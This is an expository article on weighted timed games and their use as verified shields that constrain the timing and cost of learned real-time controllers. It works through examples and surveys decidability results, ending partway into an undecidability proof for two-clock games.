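# One-clock weighted timed games as shields for learned real-time controllers

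## Timed games, accumulated cost and shields

A weighted timed game is a mathematical model of a system that two players steer in real time. One player, the controller, has to bring the system to a goal. The other represents whatever the controller does not command, such as traffic, people or other machines. Time spent and steps taken add to a running cost, and the aim is to find the lowest total cost that the controller can guarantee however the other player behaves. *On the Value Problem in Weighted Timed Games* (Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey, 2015) dates the model to the early 2000s, when computer scientists wanted a way to reason about the use and allocation of resources in real-time systems.

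A shield is a verified component that restricts or replaces a controller's actions so that a stated guarantee holds. Engineers mostly use shields with learned agents, which are controllers obtained by training whose decisions nobody has verified. If the guarantee concerns time and cost, a weighted timed game is an obvious source for the shield, provided the game can be solved. An algorithm can compute the guaranteed cost exactly for games with one clock, but *(Un)Decidability of Two-Clock Weighted Timed Games* (Guilmant, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can do so for every game with two. This is why one-clock games are of interest. There are proofs about one-clock games and experiments with shields around learned agents, but apparently no published system combines the two, so the properties of a combined design have to be worked out from the parts.

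### Timed automata

*A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) starts from the finite automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. A finite automaton captures the order of events but not the time between them, which is a serious omission for the paper's two examples, the control systems of an aeroplane and a toaster.

Alur and Dill considered three ways to model time. In the first, every event falls on the tick of a common clock. Times are then whole numbers, and ordinary automata theory applies after a small translation, but the modeller must choose the tick length in advance, which limits the model's accuracy. In the second, events can happen at any moment, but the model records only whole-number clock readings, so the times are again approximate. They preferred the third, dense time, in which an event can happen at any real-valued moment. Dense time is the natural choice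 for physical processes, but it is harder mathematically because the system has infinitely many states.

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with a finite number of clocks, which are real-valued timers. Each transition may have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the transition occurs, and may reset some clocks to zero. In Alur and Dill's example, a channel delivers every message within 3 to 5 time units of receiving it. The transition for "message received" resets a clock x, and the transition for "message delivered" has the guard 3 ≤ x ≤ 5. Any number of other transitions can occur in between, since x keeps running until a transition resets it. This is an advantage over models that only bound the time between consecutive transitions.

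Later papers call the discrete states locations, and use "state" or "configuration" for a location together with the clock readings. With one clock, a configuration is a pair (ℓ, x) of a location and a number. Anything one wants to know about a location is therefore a function of a single variable, which one can draw as a curve, and much of what makes one-clock games tractable starts from this.

### Two players and a running cost

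Dividing the locations of a timed automaton between two players, Min and Max, turns it into a game. *Approximating the Value of Time-Bounded Weighted Timed Games* (Vialard and Ouaknine, 2026) uses the turn-based definition, in which the player who owns the current location decides how long to stay there and which transition to take next, subject to the guards. Min tries to reach a goal location at the lowest cost. Max tries to keep Min from reaching one or, failing that, to make the cost high. In a shielded system, Min is the learned agent together with its shield, and Max is the environment.

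Turn-taking restricts the model because Max cannot interrupt while Min waits. Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey also treat a concurrent form in which both players propose a delay and a transition at the same time, the shorter delay takes effect, and Max wins ties. In the turn-based form, a modeller has to give Max its own location wherever the environment can intervene.

Cost enters in two ways. Every location has a rate, the cost per unit of time spent there, and every transition has a weight, which the system incurs at once on taking it. Staying for a delay d in location ℓ and then taking transition e costs

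d × rate(ℓ) + weight(e).

For example, spending 1.5 time units in a location with rate 5 and then taking a transition of weight 1 costs 1.5 × 5 + 1 = 8.5. The cost of a run is the sum of these amounts over all its steps up to the goal. A run that never reaches the goal is defined to have infinite cost, even if every location on it has rate 0. Min therefore puts reaching the goal ahead of reducing cost. It is also usual to assume that no player gets stuck, so a run either ends in a goal location or goes on for ever.

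Some models need urgent locations, where no time may pass. A game with several clocks can imitate an urgent location by resetting a spare clock on entry and requiring it to be 0 on exit. A one-clock game usually has no clock to spare, so *Decidability of One-Clock Weighted Timed Games with Arbitrary Weights* (Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier, 2022) includes urgent locations in its definition of the game.

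Cost accumulates during a run but does not restrict it. Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey stress that guards can test clocks but not the accumulated cost. A modeller therefore cannot add a transition that is enabled when the cost reaches 15 units, and has to solve the game to enforce a limit on cost.

A strategy for a player is a rule that gives, for every finite run ending in one of that player's locations, a delay and a transition. It may use the whole history. A strategy that looks only at the present configuration is memoryless. Once both players have fixed a strategy, σ for Min and τ for Max, there is exactly one run from each starting configuration, and the value of the game there is

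Val(ℓ, x) = inf over σ of ( sup over τ of cost(ℓ, x, σ, τ) ).

For a fixed σ, the supremum over Max's strategies is the worst-case accumulated cost of σ. The infimum over σ is then the lowest worst-case cost that the controller can get arbitrarily close to, though there may be no strategy that reaches it exactly, which will matter later. In turn-based games, swapping the infimum and supremum gives the same value, so the controller's guarantee is no weaker if the environment knows its whole program in advance.

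### A robot, two lanes and a door

*Optimal Strategies in Priced Timed Game Automata* (Bouyer, Cassez and colleagues, 2004) opens with a game small enough to solve by hand. The numbers below come from that game, and the delivery robot is an invented example to give them a concrete meaning.

A robot waits in an aisle, where cost accumulates at rate 5. A clock x starts at 0 and is never reset. The robot chooses when to commit to its delivery, but must do so by x = 2. The site's traffic system then immediately sends it into lane A or lane B, each leading to a door that opens at x = 2. Cost accumulates at rate 10 in lane A, and going through the door there costs 1. In lane B the rate is 1 and the door costs 7. The delivery is complete when the robot has gone through a door.

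In the game, the aisle and the two lanes are locations controlled by Min. The traffic system plays as Max and picks the lane in an urgent location between the aisle and the lanes. The 2004 version uses a second clock only to force this choice to be immediate. The urgent location has the same effect, so the game needs only one clock.

Once in a lane, the robot can do nothing better than go through the door as soon as it opens. The only real decision is the moment t at which it commits. The two possible totals are

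- lane A: 5t + 10(2 − t) + 1 = 21 − 5t
- lane B: 5t + 1(2 − t) + 7 = 9 + 4t

and since Max chooses the lane, committing at t guarantees a cost of max(21 − 5t, 9 + 4t) and nothing lower.

| Robot commits at | Total through lane A | Total through lane B | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| t = 1 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| t = 4/3 | 14⅓ | 14⅓ | 14⅓ |
| t = 3/2 | 13½ | 15 | 15 |
| t = 2 | 11 | 17 | 17 |

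The first expression falls with t and the second rises, so the larger of the two is lowest when they are equal and either choice by the traffic system gives the same cost. Setting 21 − 5t = 9 + 4t gives t = 4/3 and a cost of 14⅓, which is the value of the game from the aisle at x = 0.

The table also illustrates Alur and Dill's point about dense time. A model with one tick per time unit would allow only t = 0, 1 or 2, so the best guarantee would be 16. Ticks of a third of a unit would include the optimal time, but we would know to use thirds only after solving the game.

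### A value that no strategy attains

The robot has a best strategy: commit at 4/3. Other games have a value and no strategy that achieves it. Bouyer, Larsen and colleagues (2006), in *Almost Optimal Strategies in One Clock Priced Timed Games*, give a very small one. Min starts at x = 0 in a location with rate 10 and has to spend some time there, however short. Play then moves to a location with rate 1 and reaches the goal when x = 1. If Min waits for δ in the first location, the total is

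10δ + 1(1 − δ) = 1 + 9δ.

Min can make δ arbitrarily small, so the value is 1. But δ cannot be 0, so every strategy for Min has a cost greater than 1.

This game shows the difference between two problems. The value problem is to decide whether the value is at most c. The existence problem is to decide whether Min has a strategy that guarantees a cost of at most c whatever Max does. For c = 1 in this game, the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no. Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey pointed out in 2015 that the literature had been mixing the two. The existing algorithms were for the value problem and the impossibility results were about the existence problem, so the results did not contradict one another as directly as people had assumed.

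With a strict limit ("less than c"), the answers can also differ the other way round, so that Min has a strategy that always costs less than c even though the game's value is not less than c. In another of their examples, Max first waits for 1 − ε at rate 1, with ε as small as it likes but never 0. Min then has to wait for some positive time, also at rate 1, and can choose ε/2. The total cost is 1 − ε/2, which is below 1 whatever ε Max chose. But Max can bring the total as close to 1 as it wants by choosing a small enough ε, so the value is 1.

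This problem arises only when the limit c is set exactly at the value, so a designer can avoid it by leaving some margin. An ε-optimal strategy guarantees a cost within ε of the value, and whenever the value is finite, such a strategy exists for every ε > 0 by the definition of an infimum. So if c is above the value by any amount, one can take ε to be that amount, and the answer to both questions is yes. In the game above, a limit of 1.01 allows any δ up to about 0.0011, though a real machine may not be able to hit a window of 0.0011 time units.

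Strict conditions such as "some positive time" are one cause of unattained values, but Monmege and colleagues note that values can still be unattained when every guard is written with ≤ and ≥. In one of their games the cause is a loop. Min chooses a moment t between 0 and 1, and Max either ends the game at a cost of 1 − t or returns play to the start at a cost of 2t − 1. Min can also end the game directly at a cost of 1.

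- At t = 1/2 the loop is free. Max can go round it for as long as Min keeps choosing 1/2, and Min's only way out costs 1.
- At t = 1/2 − ε each round gives Min a refund of 2ε. If Max ends the game in the first round, the cost is 1/2 + ε. If Max keeps looping, the refunds reach 1/2 after 1/(4ε) rounds, and Min can then leave for 1 and a total of 1/2.

The value is therefore 1/2, and again Min can only approach it. Min also has to count rounds here, so a memoryless strategy is not enough. The example depends on negative weights, which reduce the running total. Bouyer and colleagues showed in 2006 that when all weights and rates are zero or positive, every one-clock game has a memoryless ε-optimal strategy for every ε > 0, and an algorithm can compute it. Attaining the value exactly can still require memory in such games, even where it is possible. Memoryless strategies are useful for shields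 because a small processor can store and look up a list of clock intervals for each location, with an instruction for each interval.

### Shields, and why an agent's timing needs one

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns a policy with a high expected reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that sits either before or after the agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the action the agent chose and replaces it if necessary. According to Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a pre-shield is simple to use with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, while a post-shield works with almost any agent but can confuse training, because the reward may belong to an action the agent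 did not choose.

Either way, the shield comes from a model of the environment. To get an absolute guarantee, the designer treats the environment as an opponent, solves the resulting game, and has the shield permit only actions after which the guarantee can still be kept, whatever the environment does next. Koenighofer and colleagues concede that this worst-case view may be too cautious, since it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. But it needs no probabilities, which are often unavailable. A pre-shield would give the robot the times at which it may commit. A post-shield would hold back a commitment that came too early, and would commit on the robot's behalf if the robot waited too long.

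Most work on shields deals with which actions an agent takes. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) extended shields to the timing of those actions. They computed timed shields from timed automata and tested them on a platoon of cars. They argued that engineers can rarely verify a learned system completely before it runs, and that a missed deadline in a safety-critical real-time system has serious consequences.

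*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about how well learned agents handle time. It introduces a small simulated kitchen in which an agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for a cooking time that it cannot see, and delivers the soup. Networks without memory showed limited ability even on the basic timing tasks. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, managed them if their memory was large enough, though the two kinds tested differed in how well they adapted to new durations. Success on the basic task does not prove that an agent has a sense of time, because trying the oven door repeatedly from the start works for any cooking time. A robot that can commit only once cannot use this strategy.

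Pednekar and colleagues hid the time on purpose, and a real controller can simply read a clock. The robot example suggests that a clock is not enough. Suppose the traffic system picks lane A with probability p, whenever the robot commits. The average cost of committing at t is

p(21 − 5t) + (1 − p)(9 + 4t) = 9 + 12p + (4 − 9p)t.

This is a straight line in t. If p is above 4/9, it slopes down and the average cost is lowest at t = 2. If p is below 4/9, it slopes up and the average cost is lowest at t = 0. An agent that has learned the averages perfectly will choose one end or the other, and has no reason to prefer 4/3 at any p. With p = 0.9, it waits until t = 2 and averages 11.6, but one delivery in ten costs 17. If the traffic system then starts to prefer lane B, 17 becomes the usual cost. The agent was trained correctly to minimise average cost, but the operator wanted a limit on the cost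 of each delivery. Holding the robot to 4/3 provides that limit, but every delivery then costs 14⅓, almost a quarter more than the 11.6 average.

Experiments with agents that choose their own timing suggest the same. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents for a fighting game to choose both a move and how long to hold it. Learned durations could match well-chosen fixed ones, but learned durations alone did not make the agents robust.

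*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the kind of shield considered here. Its agent keeps a simulated pendulum, cart-pole or quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) stable, and at each step chooses a control input and the time until its next decision. The shield predicts the state at that next decision. If the predicted state crosses a safety threshold, a conventional controller takes over and acts again after the shortest permitted interval. Three of the paper's comparisons concern timing.

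- The conventional controller, run at a fixed interval equal to the agent's average, lost stability on all three systems, with runs that lasted 1.1 to 2.4 seconds on average. Long gaps between decisions were safe only at well-chosen moments.
- When they dropped the shield and instead trained an agent to respect the same safety condition on average, up to 35% hard violations remained at the best checkpoint.
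- Without the shield, the agent's average interval was shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and it held the systems less steadily.

In Haroon and colleagues' evaluation, however, agents trained with a second learning algorithm never triggered the shield on these three systems, over 100 episodes for each trained model. This does not show that good enough training makes the shield redundant, because 100 episodes provide little evidence about rare situations and none about an environment that behaves differently from the simulator, which is the case a worst-case guarantee is for. Their guarantee is also narrower than what the robot needs. It covers stability around a fixed operating point, for a linear approximation of the system, and does not limit the cost of reaching a goal.

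## Whether the guarantee needs a cost limit or only timing limits

The operator of the delivery robot wanted a limit on the cost of each delivery, which requires a model with costs. Many guarantees for real-time controllers limit only timing, such as "never act before 1 s" or "always respond within 3 s". For these, the designer can leave out the weights and rates. An algorithm can then solve the game for any number of clocks, and working tools exist. Anyone building a shield should therefore first decide whether the guarantee needs a cost limit.

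### Timed safety games

Both rules are safety properties, meaning that something bad must never happen. For a deadline, the bad event is a response not arriving in time. A request resets a clock x, and if x passes 3 without a response, the model moves to a bad location.

A timed safety game is a timed automaton with a set of bad states, in which some actions belong to the controller and the rest to the environment. The controller wins if it can stay out of the bad states for ever, whatever the environment does. In the version that Benattar, Cassez and colleagues (2012), in *Control and Synthesis of Non-Interferent Timed Systems*, use, a controller gives a set of options for each state: some of its own actions and possibly "do nothing", which lets time pass. They cite two results about these games:

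- Deciding whether the controller can win is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm exists whose running time grows at most exponentially with the size of the model, and that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid exponential growth.
- If the controller can win, there is a most permissive winning controller, which offers every safe option in every state. It is also memoryless.

The second result is the basis of a pre-shield. Any controller, including a learned agent, that always picks from the most permissive sets also avoids the bad states, as long as it does not take infinitely many actions in a finite time.

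The games are decidable because guards compare clocks only with whole numbers. With one clock and no guard constant above 5, the clock's readings fall into 12 classes: the six whole numbers from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. Two readings in the same class satisfy the same guards and pass through the same later classes as time passes, so an infinite game reduces to a finite one. *Reachability-time games on timed automata* (Jurdziński and Trivedi, 2009) defines the classes for several clocks, usually called regions, which also fix the order of the clocks' fractional parts. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks but stays finite.

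One can solve the finite game backwards, using a method that Koenighofer and colleagues describe for discrete time. The method starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, until there are none left to add. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can always stay safe. In the timed version, letting time pass is one more kind of move.

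UPPAAL Tiga solves timed games using zones, which are sets of clock readings defined by simple inequalities. According to *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*, its algorithm can often stop long before exploring every state. *UPPAAL-Tiga* (Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues, 2007) reported an industrial case study on climate control for pig and poultry stables, with a tool chain that ran from the game to production code. If the controller cannot win, the tool can output a strategy for the environment as proof, which is often the quickest way to find out what is wrong with a specification. Either side can act at any time in Tiga's games, and the environment has priority, so a designer does not have to add special locations where the environment can interrupt.

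The specification should be deterministic, meaning that each action at each moment leads to only one next state. *One-clock synthesis problems* (2026) gives undecidability results for games in which a nondeterministic automaton defines winning, even if that automaton has a single clock. Benattar and colleagues point out that some nondeterministic timed automata cannot be made deterministic, so it is better to write the specification deterministically from the start.

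Another problem is that a controller can stay safe by doing nothing. According to UPPAAL's current documentation, *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, a strategy for a safety query has no notion of progress and may include infinite loops. A shield built from "never enter an occupied lane" would therefore let the robot wait in the aisle forever. UPPAAL can also search for a strategy that reaches a goal, but that strategy gives only one action in each state, so it can serve as a fallback but not as a list of actions for the agent to choose from. Putting a deadline on the whole task is usually easier. Koenighofer and colleagues count "reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, and a shield for it has to allow progress.

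A deadline only helps if time passes. A strategy that takes infinitely many actions in a finite time never reaches the deadline in the model, and no machine could carry it out. In 2007 Behrmann and colleagues left preventing such strategies to a future version of Tiga. A designer can rule them out by requiring every loop in the model to take some minimum time.

Timed games can also handle known delays between a command and its effect. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, give the example of a conveyor belt on which a box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each of several stations. A piston must kick the box while it is at the last station, and the controller has to schedule the kick either 13 or 22 seconds ahead. When the box arrives two stations before the last, it will reach the piston within 20 seconds and leave after at least 24, so a kick scheduled for 22 seconds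 later always works. If each stay instead lasts 6 to 10 seconds, the box may leave after 18 seconds or arrive only after 20, and no strategy works. Larsen and Zimmermann proved that such games are decidable if the number of scheduled actions waiting to take effect is bounded, and undecidable otherwise, but they did not build a shield. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents shields for discrete systems whose inputs arrive late and lists a version for timed automata as future work.

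### From a specification to a post-shield

Bloem and colleagues used a light switch's specification to illustrate how they construct timed shields. Once on, the light must stay on for between 1 and 5 time units. While off, it must blink at least once every 3 units. The only outputs are "on" and "off", so blinking means switching on again by x = 3, where x is a clock that restarts at each switch.

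The post-shield takes five steps.

1. Build a monitor, which is a copy of the specification that only reads outputs and moves to an error location when it sees something the specification does not allow. An "off" at x = 0.4 is an error, and so is a light still on when x passes 5. Bloem and colleagues prove that a system meets the specification exactly when the monitor running beside it can never reach the error location.
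2. Make a second monitor, which reads the shield's outputs instead of the agent's. The first monitor may end up in its error location, because the agent may make mistakes. The second must not.
3. Build a control automaton with all the moves open to the shield. Before a fault, the shield can only copy the agent's output. After a fault, it can choose any output at any time. It also has a last-chance action, for states in which any further delay would leave the winning region.
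4. Combine the two monitors and the control automaton into a timed safety game, and ask UPPAAL Tiga for a strategy that keeps the second monitor out of its error location.
5. Run the combined automaton with that strategy as the shield. The strategy removes every transition that leaves the winning region. Several safe outputs may remain in a state.

For the light switch, the winning region consists of "on" with x at most 5 and "off" with x at most 3, so the last chance comes exactly at the deadline. It can also come earlier. Suppose a door must be open within 3 seconds of a request and takes up to 2 seconds to open after the command. The last chance to send the command is then 1 second after the request. If the controller still hasn't sent it at 2 seconds, the deadline hasn't passed, but the door may not open until second 4, so this state is already outside the winning region. The model needs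 another clock to time the door, which is not a problem in a safety game.

Bloem and colleagues define a timed post-shield by two properties:

- *Correctness.* For every system, faulty or not, the system together with the shield satisfies the specification.
- *No unnecessary deviation.* As long as the agent's actions are all correct and the run has not reached a last-chance state, the shield passes them on unaltered. A correct action is one that keeps the game in the winning region.

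The exception for last-chance states exists because the shield cannot detect whether the agent is about to produce an output. If the agent is due to switch the light off at exactly x = 5, the shield may already have done so. This matters for learned agents because an agent that saves cost by waiting will tend to act right at the deadline.

The shield is correct for every possible agent because its construction uses no model of the agent. The agent can be a neural network of any size, and retraining it does not invalidate the shield. The guarantee still depends on the specification, including any model of the environment it contains. As expected, the shielded car platoons never crashed in the simulator world for which Bloem and colleagues had built the shield.

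### The pre-shield

A pre-shield needs fewer components. The game contains only one monitor and a control automaton, which has one location and can produce any output at any time. The solution gives the safe outputs for each zone of clock readings. At run time, the shield tracks the current state and sends the agent the list of safe outputs for that state. The list includes "wait" as long as waiting is safe. When the time for waiting runs out, the shield sends the list again without "wait", and the agent has to act at once.

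There are again two defining properties. Correctness means that no wrong action is on the list, and *no unnecessary restriction* means that every correct action is on it. Together they leave the designer no freedom, because the list has to be exactly the set of correct actions. For the light switch this gives:

| Light | Clock | Pre-shield offers | Post-shield, if no fault has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
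| on | x < 1 | wait | blocks "off" |
| on | 1 ≤ x < 5 | wait, off | passes on either choice |
| on | x = 5 | off | may switch off itself |
| off | x < 3 | wait, on | passes on either choice |
| off | x = 3 | on | may switch on itself |

A pre-shield's guarantee depends on the agent choosing from the list. A network that computes for longer than the time left has in effect waited when waiting was no longer allowed. A post-shield handles this case with its last-chance action, so a careful design might use both.

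### Handing control back after a fault

After a fault, the basic post-shield has full control, and its construction does not determine when the agent gets it back. This is a serious drawback if the shield's specification covers only a small part of a complex task that the agent performs. Bloem and colleagues therefore added guaranteed recovery, which means that from some moment after the fault the shield passes on the agent's outputs again. A stronger version requires this to happen within a limit T.

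The shield sees the agent's outputs but not its internal state, and it can return control safely only once it and the agent are synchronized. Bloem and colleagues assume that the error is transient, meaning that it happens once and the agent behaves correctly before and after it. They describe each possible error with a fault model, which is two copies of the specification linked by the error. The error may put the system in the wrong location, reset a clock that should have kept running, miss a reset, or swap the values of several clocks. After a fault, the shield follows all the fault models at once and drops any that are inconsistent with what the agent does next. It returns control when its state matches that of the remaining models.

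Suppose the light is off, the shield's clock reads 2, and the agent wrongly sends "off" again. In one fault model, the agent's clock is still at 2, and in another it has reset to 0. If the agent sends "on" half a unit later, both models reach the same state (light on, clock at 0), the shield forwards the output, and recovery is complete. If the agent stays silent past x = 3, the shield has to switch the light on itself. The silence rules out the first model, because a system with its clock at 3 would have had to act. The shield then has to resynchronize with an agent that behaves as if the light were still off.

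Covering every transient fault in a category takes exponentially many fault models, according to Bloem and colleagues. For example, a faulty reset can affect any combination of clocks, and n clocks have 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations, which is 7 for three clocks and 1,023 for ten. Faults that also change the location multiply the number again. Each fault model adds an automaton with its own clocks to the game that Tiga has to solve. A specification with one clock needs fewer fault models, though the game as a whole still has many clocks.

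Some systems have no recovering shield. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that never resets one of its clocks. If a fault changes that clock's value, the shield and the system can never agree again. The delivery robot also has a clock that is never reset.

How soon the shield can return control to a learned agent depends largely on whether the agent has memory. A policy that reads the location and the shield's clock before every decision has no internal state that could get out of sync, so the shield can return control at the next decision. Recurrent networks do have such a state. The assumption of a single error is also doubtful for learned agents, which tend to repeat a mistake whenever the same situation recurs. Repeated mistakes void the guarantee of recovery but not the guarantee of correctness.

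### Enforcement by delaying events

An older way to enforce timing rules is to delay events. *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) puts an enforcer between a sender and a receiver. If the rule requires at least 5 time units between requests, and requests arrive at times 4 and 5, the enforcer forwards the first at once and holds the second until time 9. It keeps events in order and delays each one no longer than necessary.

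Delaying events can enforce "never act before 1 s" but not "always respond within 3 s", since it cannot produce an event that never came. It can even make things worse. One of Pinisetty and colleagues' rules requires a request within the first 5 units of every 10, followed by a grant. The enforcer has to hold the request until it sees the grant, and if the grant comes at time 8, it is too late to release the request. They also assume that delaying one event does not affect what the sender does next. This may hold for messages to a server, but a learned agent observes the result of its last action before choosing another.

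Later work relaxed the method in several ways. *Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* lets the enforcer drop events that no delay can repair, and Pinisetty and Jéron accounted for the finite memory available for held events. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, by Renard, Falcone and colleagues, adds events that the enforcer can see but not hold back, such as a pilot's commands. Some rules then become unenforceable, because a sequence of these events can break them whatever the enforcer does. The enforcer therefore has to consider every possible sequence of uncontrollable events in advance, which is close to solving a game.

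Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues judge in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) that enforcers based on dense-time timed automata can generally only delay events and do not suit reactive systems. The timed shields of 2020 are an exception because they can block an output and produce one of their own. Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer uses hybrid automata, in which quantities such as speed and distance follow differential equations. In their cruise-control example, it delays one acceleration command by 0.29 seconds, suppresses another, and inserts commands to cruise and to slow down between the controller's ticks. A rule such as "stay more than 10 metres from the car ahead" needs a hybrid model unless the designer can translate it into safe time limits beforehand. Wu, Wang and colleagues built shields in *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) for rules about signal values, such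 as an engine's air-fuel ratio, and these shields correct the value within the same clock cycle.

### Guarantees that need weights

The guarantee needs weights when it limits a quantity that builds up at different rates in different locations. Energy is the usual example, since a motor draws more current in one mode than in another. Wear and heat can also build up this way.

Total time is a borderline case. A limit on the time from start to goal needs only one more clock, which no transition resets, and a bad location for when the time runs out. UPPAAL's query language also has a form that sets a time limit for reaching the goal. Jurdziński and Trivedi proved that an algorithm can compute exactly the lowest time that the controller can guarantee, for any number of clocks, and that the problem is EXPTIME-complete with two or more clocks. They also showed that within a region this time is always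 either a whole number or a whole number minus the reading of one clock. The players therefore need to consider only waiting until some clock shows a whole number, or as close to it as strict guards allow. The robot's best moment to commit was 4/3 because its cost rates were 5, 10 and 1. Unequal rates like these move the best moments away from whole numbers, and a finite set of regions no longer represents the game.

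A limit on the total time spent in only some of the locations needs a cost limit. For example, "the heater may be on for at most 20 minutes in total" would need a clock that pauses whenever the heater is off, and the clocks of a timed automaton never pause. In a weighted game, the designer gives the heating locations rate 1 and the others rate 0, so the accumulated cost is the total heating time.

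A limit on the number of actions does not need weights. If wear comes from switching a relay and the limit is 50 switches, the model can keep a counter from 0 to 50 and treat the 51st switch as unsafe. This works for any quantity that grows by a whole number of units with each action. The model gets bigger as the limit rises, but it remains a timed safety game.

For a single decision, even an energy limit can reduce to a timing rule. With a limit of 15 in the robot example, lane A requires 21 − 5t ≤ 15 and lane B requires 9 + 4t ≤ 15, so the robot is safe if it commits between t = 1.2 and t = 1.5. A timed pre-shield could enforce that window. But on days when the robot has already used 0.5 on a detour, only 14.5 is left, and the window shrinks to between t = 1.3 and t = 1.375. The safe window therefore depends on the energy already used, which guards cannot test.

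Finding a fallback strategy with the lowest worst-case cost also requires weights. UPPAAL's documentation compares a permissive safety strategy to the union of all strategies that keep the system safe. When a shield takes over from the agent, it has to choose one of these strategies, and the safety game provides no basis for preferring a lower-cost one.

If the cost only has to be low on average, the designer can put it in the agent's reward and use the shield only to enforce the timing limits. UPPAAL Stratego, an extension of Tiga, similarly computes a safe strategy first and then optimises performance within it. Shielding only the timing limits is the better choice wherever a single high-cost run does no harm, because algorithms can solve the resulting game for any number of clocks.

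| Guarantee | Model needed | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never act before 1 s; always respond within 3 s | Timed safety game | Yes, with any number of clocks |
| Reach the goal within a total time T | Timed safety game with one extra clock | Yes, with any number of clocks |
| At most N actions of some kind | Timed safety game with a counter | Yes, with any number of clocks |
| Timing limits always, low cost on average | Timed safety game; cost in the agent's reward | Yes for the limits; no guarantee on the cost of a single run |
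| Energy, wear or heating time on the way to a goal at most B | Weighted timed game | Exactly with one clock; no general algorithm with two or more |
| A fallback with the lowest worst-case cost, or within ε of it | Weighted timed game | Exact value with one clock; no general algorithm for it with two or more |

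## Why a second clock can make the problem unsolvable

Designers tend to want a second clock early on. A delivery deadline runs from the start of the task and a cooldown runs from the moment the motor last stopped, so a single timer cannot measure both. Guilmant, Ouaknine and Vialard (2025), in *The Value Problem for Weighted Timed Games with Two Clocks is Undecidable*, remark that two clocks are enough for most timing constraints in practice. They also prove that the value problem for two-clock games is undecidable, so no algorithm finishes with the right answer for every such game. Some algorithms may still work on many two-clock games, or on every game of some restricted kind, but a designer who adds a second clock can no longer assume that a solver will finish.

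### From five clocks to two

The earliest results concern the existence problem (does Min have a strategy that guarantees a cost of at most c?) rather than the value problem (is the value at most c?). Brihaye, Bruyère and Raskin proved in *On Optimal Timed Strategies* (2005) that the existence problem is undecidable for games with five clocks. Bouyer, Brihaye and Markey proved the same for three clocks in 2006.

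*Optimal strategies in weighted timed games* (Markey, 2015) illustrates why these proofs do not settle the value problem. The proofs translate a computation into a game in which Min can keep the cost to 3 if and only if the computation stops. Min must wait for exactly the right time at every step, and Max can make any error add to the cost in proportion to its size. If the computation never stops, Min can make a tiny error and keep the cost only slightly above 3. Since Min can make this error as small as it likes, the value is 3 whether or not the computation stops, so the value cannot be used to tell the two cases apart.

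Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey changed the construction in 2015 and proved that the value problem is also undecidable with three clocks. In 2014, Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues had proved an undecidability result for two clocks, but only for games with negative weights. The case of two clocks and non-negative weights remained open until 2025.

| Year | Authors | Clocks | Undecidable problem | Weights |
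|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Brihaye, Bruyère and Raskin | 5 | Existence | Non-negative |
| 2006 | Bouyer, Brihaye and Markey | 3 | Existence | Non-negative |
| 2014 | Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues | 2 | Value | Positive and negative |
| 2015 | Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey | 3 | Value | Non-negative |
| 2025 | Guilmant, Ouaknine and Vialard | 2 | Value and existence | Non-negative |

The 2025 result holds even for games in which every run ends within 3 time units. This is surprising because many undecidable problems about real-time systems become decidable when total time is limited.

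### A machine with two counters

The proof starts from a very simple kind of computer. A two-counter machine has a finite set of states and two counters, c and d, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. Each state has at most one instruction, which takes one of two forms:

- Add 1 to a counter and go to a given state.
- Test a counter. If it is 0, go to one state. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to another.

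The machine halts when it reaches a final state, which has no instruction. A two-counter machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, though very slowly. Marvin Minsky's textbook *Computation* (1967) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts.

Guilmant and colleagues give a mechanical way to turn any two-counter machine into a two-clock game with these properties:

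- If the machine never halts, the value of the game is at most 61.
- If the machine halts within N steps, the value is at least 61 + 11/(12 · 30^(5N)).

An extended version of the work, *(Un)Decidability of Two-Clock Weighted Timed Games*, uses 64 instead of 61, which doesn't affect the argument. If someone had a program that solved the value problem, they could find out whether a machine halts by building the game and asking the program whether the game's value is at most 61. The machine runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. They would not need to know N, because any N puts the value above 61. No program can decide halting, so no program can solve the value problem.

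The rest of the proof constructs the game, in which Min simulates the machine and Max can stop the simulation whenever Min departs from the machine's instructions.

### Three numbers in one clock

The game has to remember c and d, which can grow without limit, using a finite set of locations and two clocks. It can do so because a clock reading is a real number and has room for any amount of information. When play enters a location that represents a state of the machine, clock y reads 0 and clock x reads

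x = 1 − 1/(2^c · 3^d · 5^n),

where n is the number of steps so far. Call the distance from x to 1 the gap. It is 1/(2^c · 3^d · 5^n), and since every whole number has only one factorization into primes, the gap determines c, d and n.

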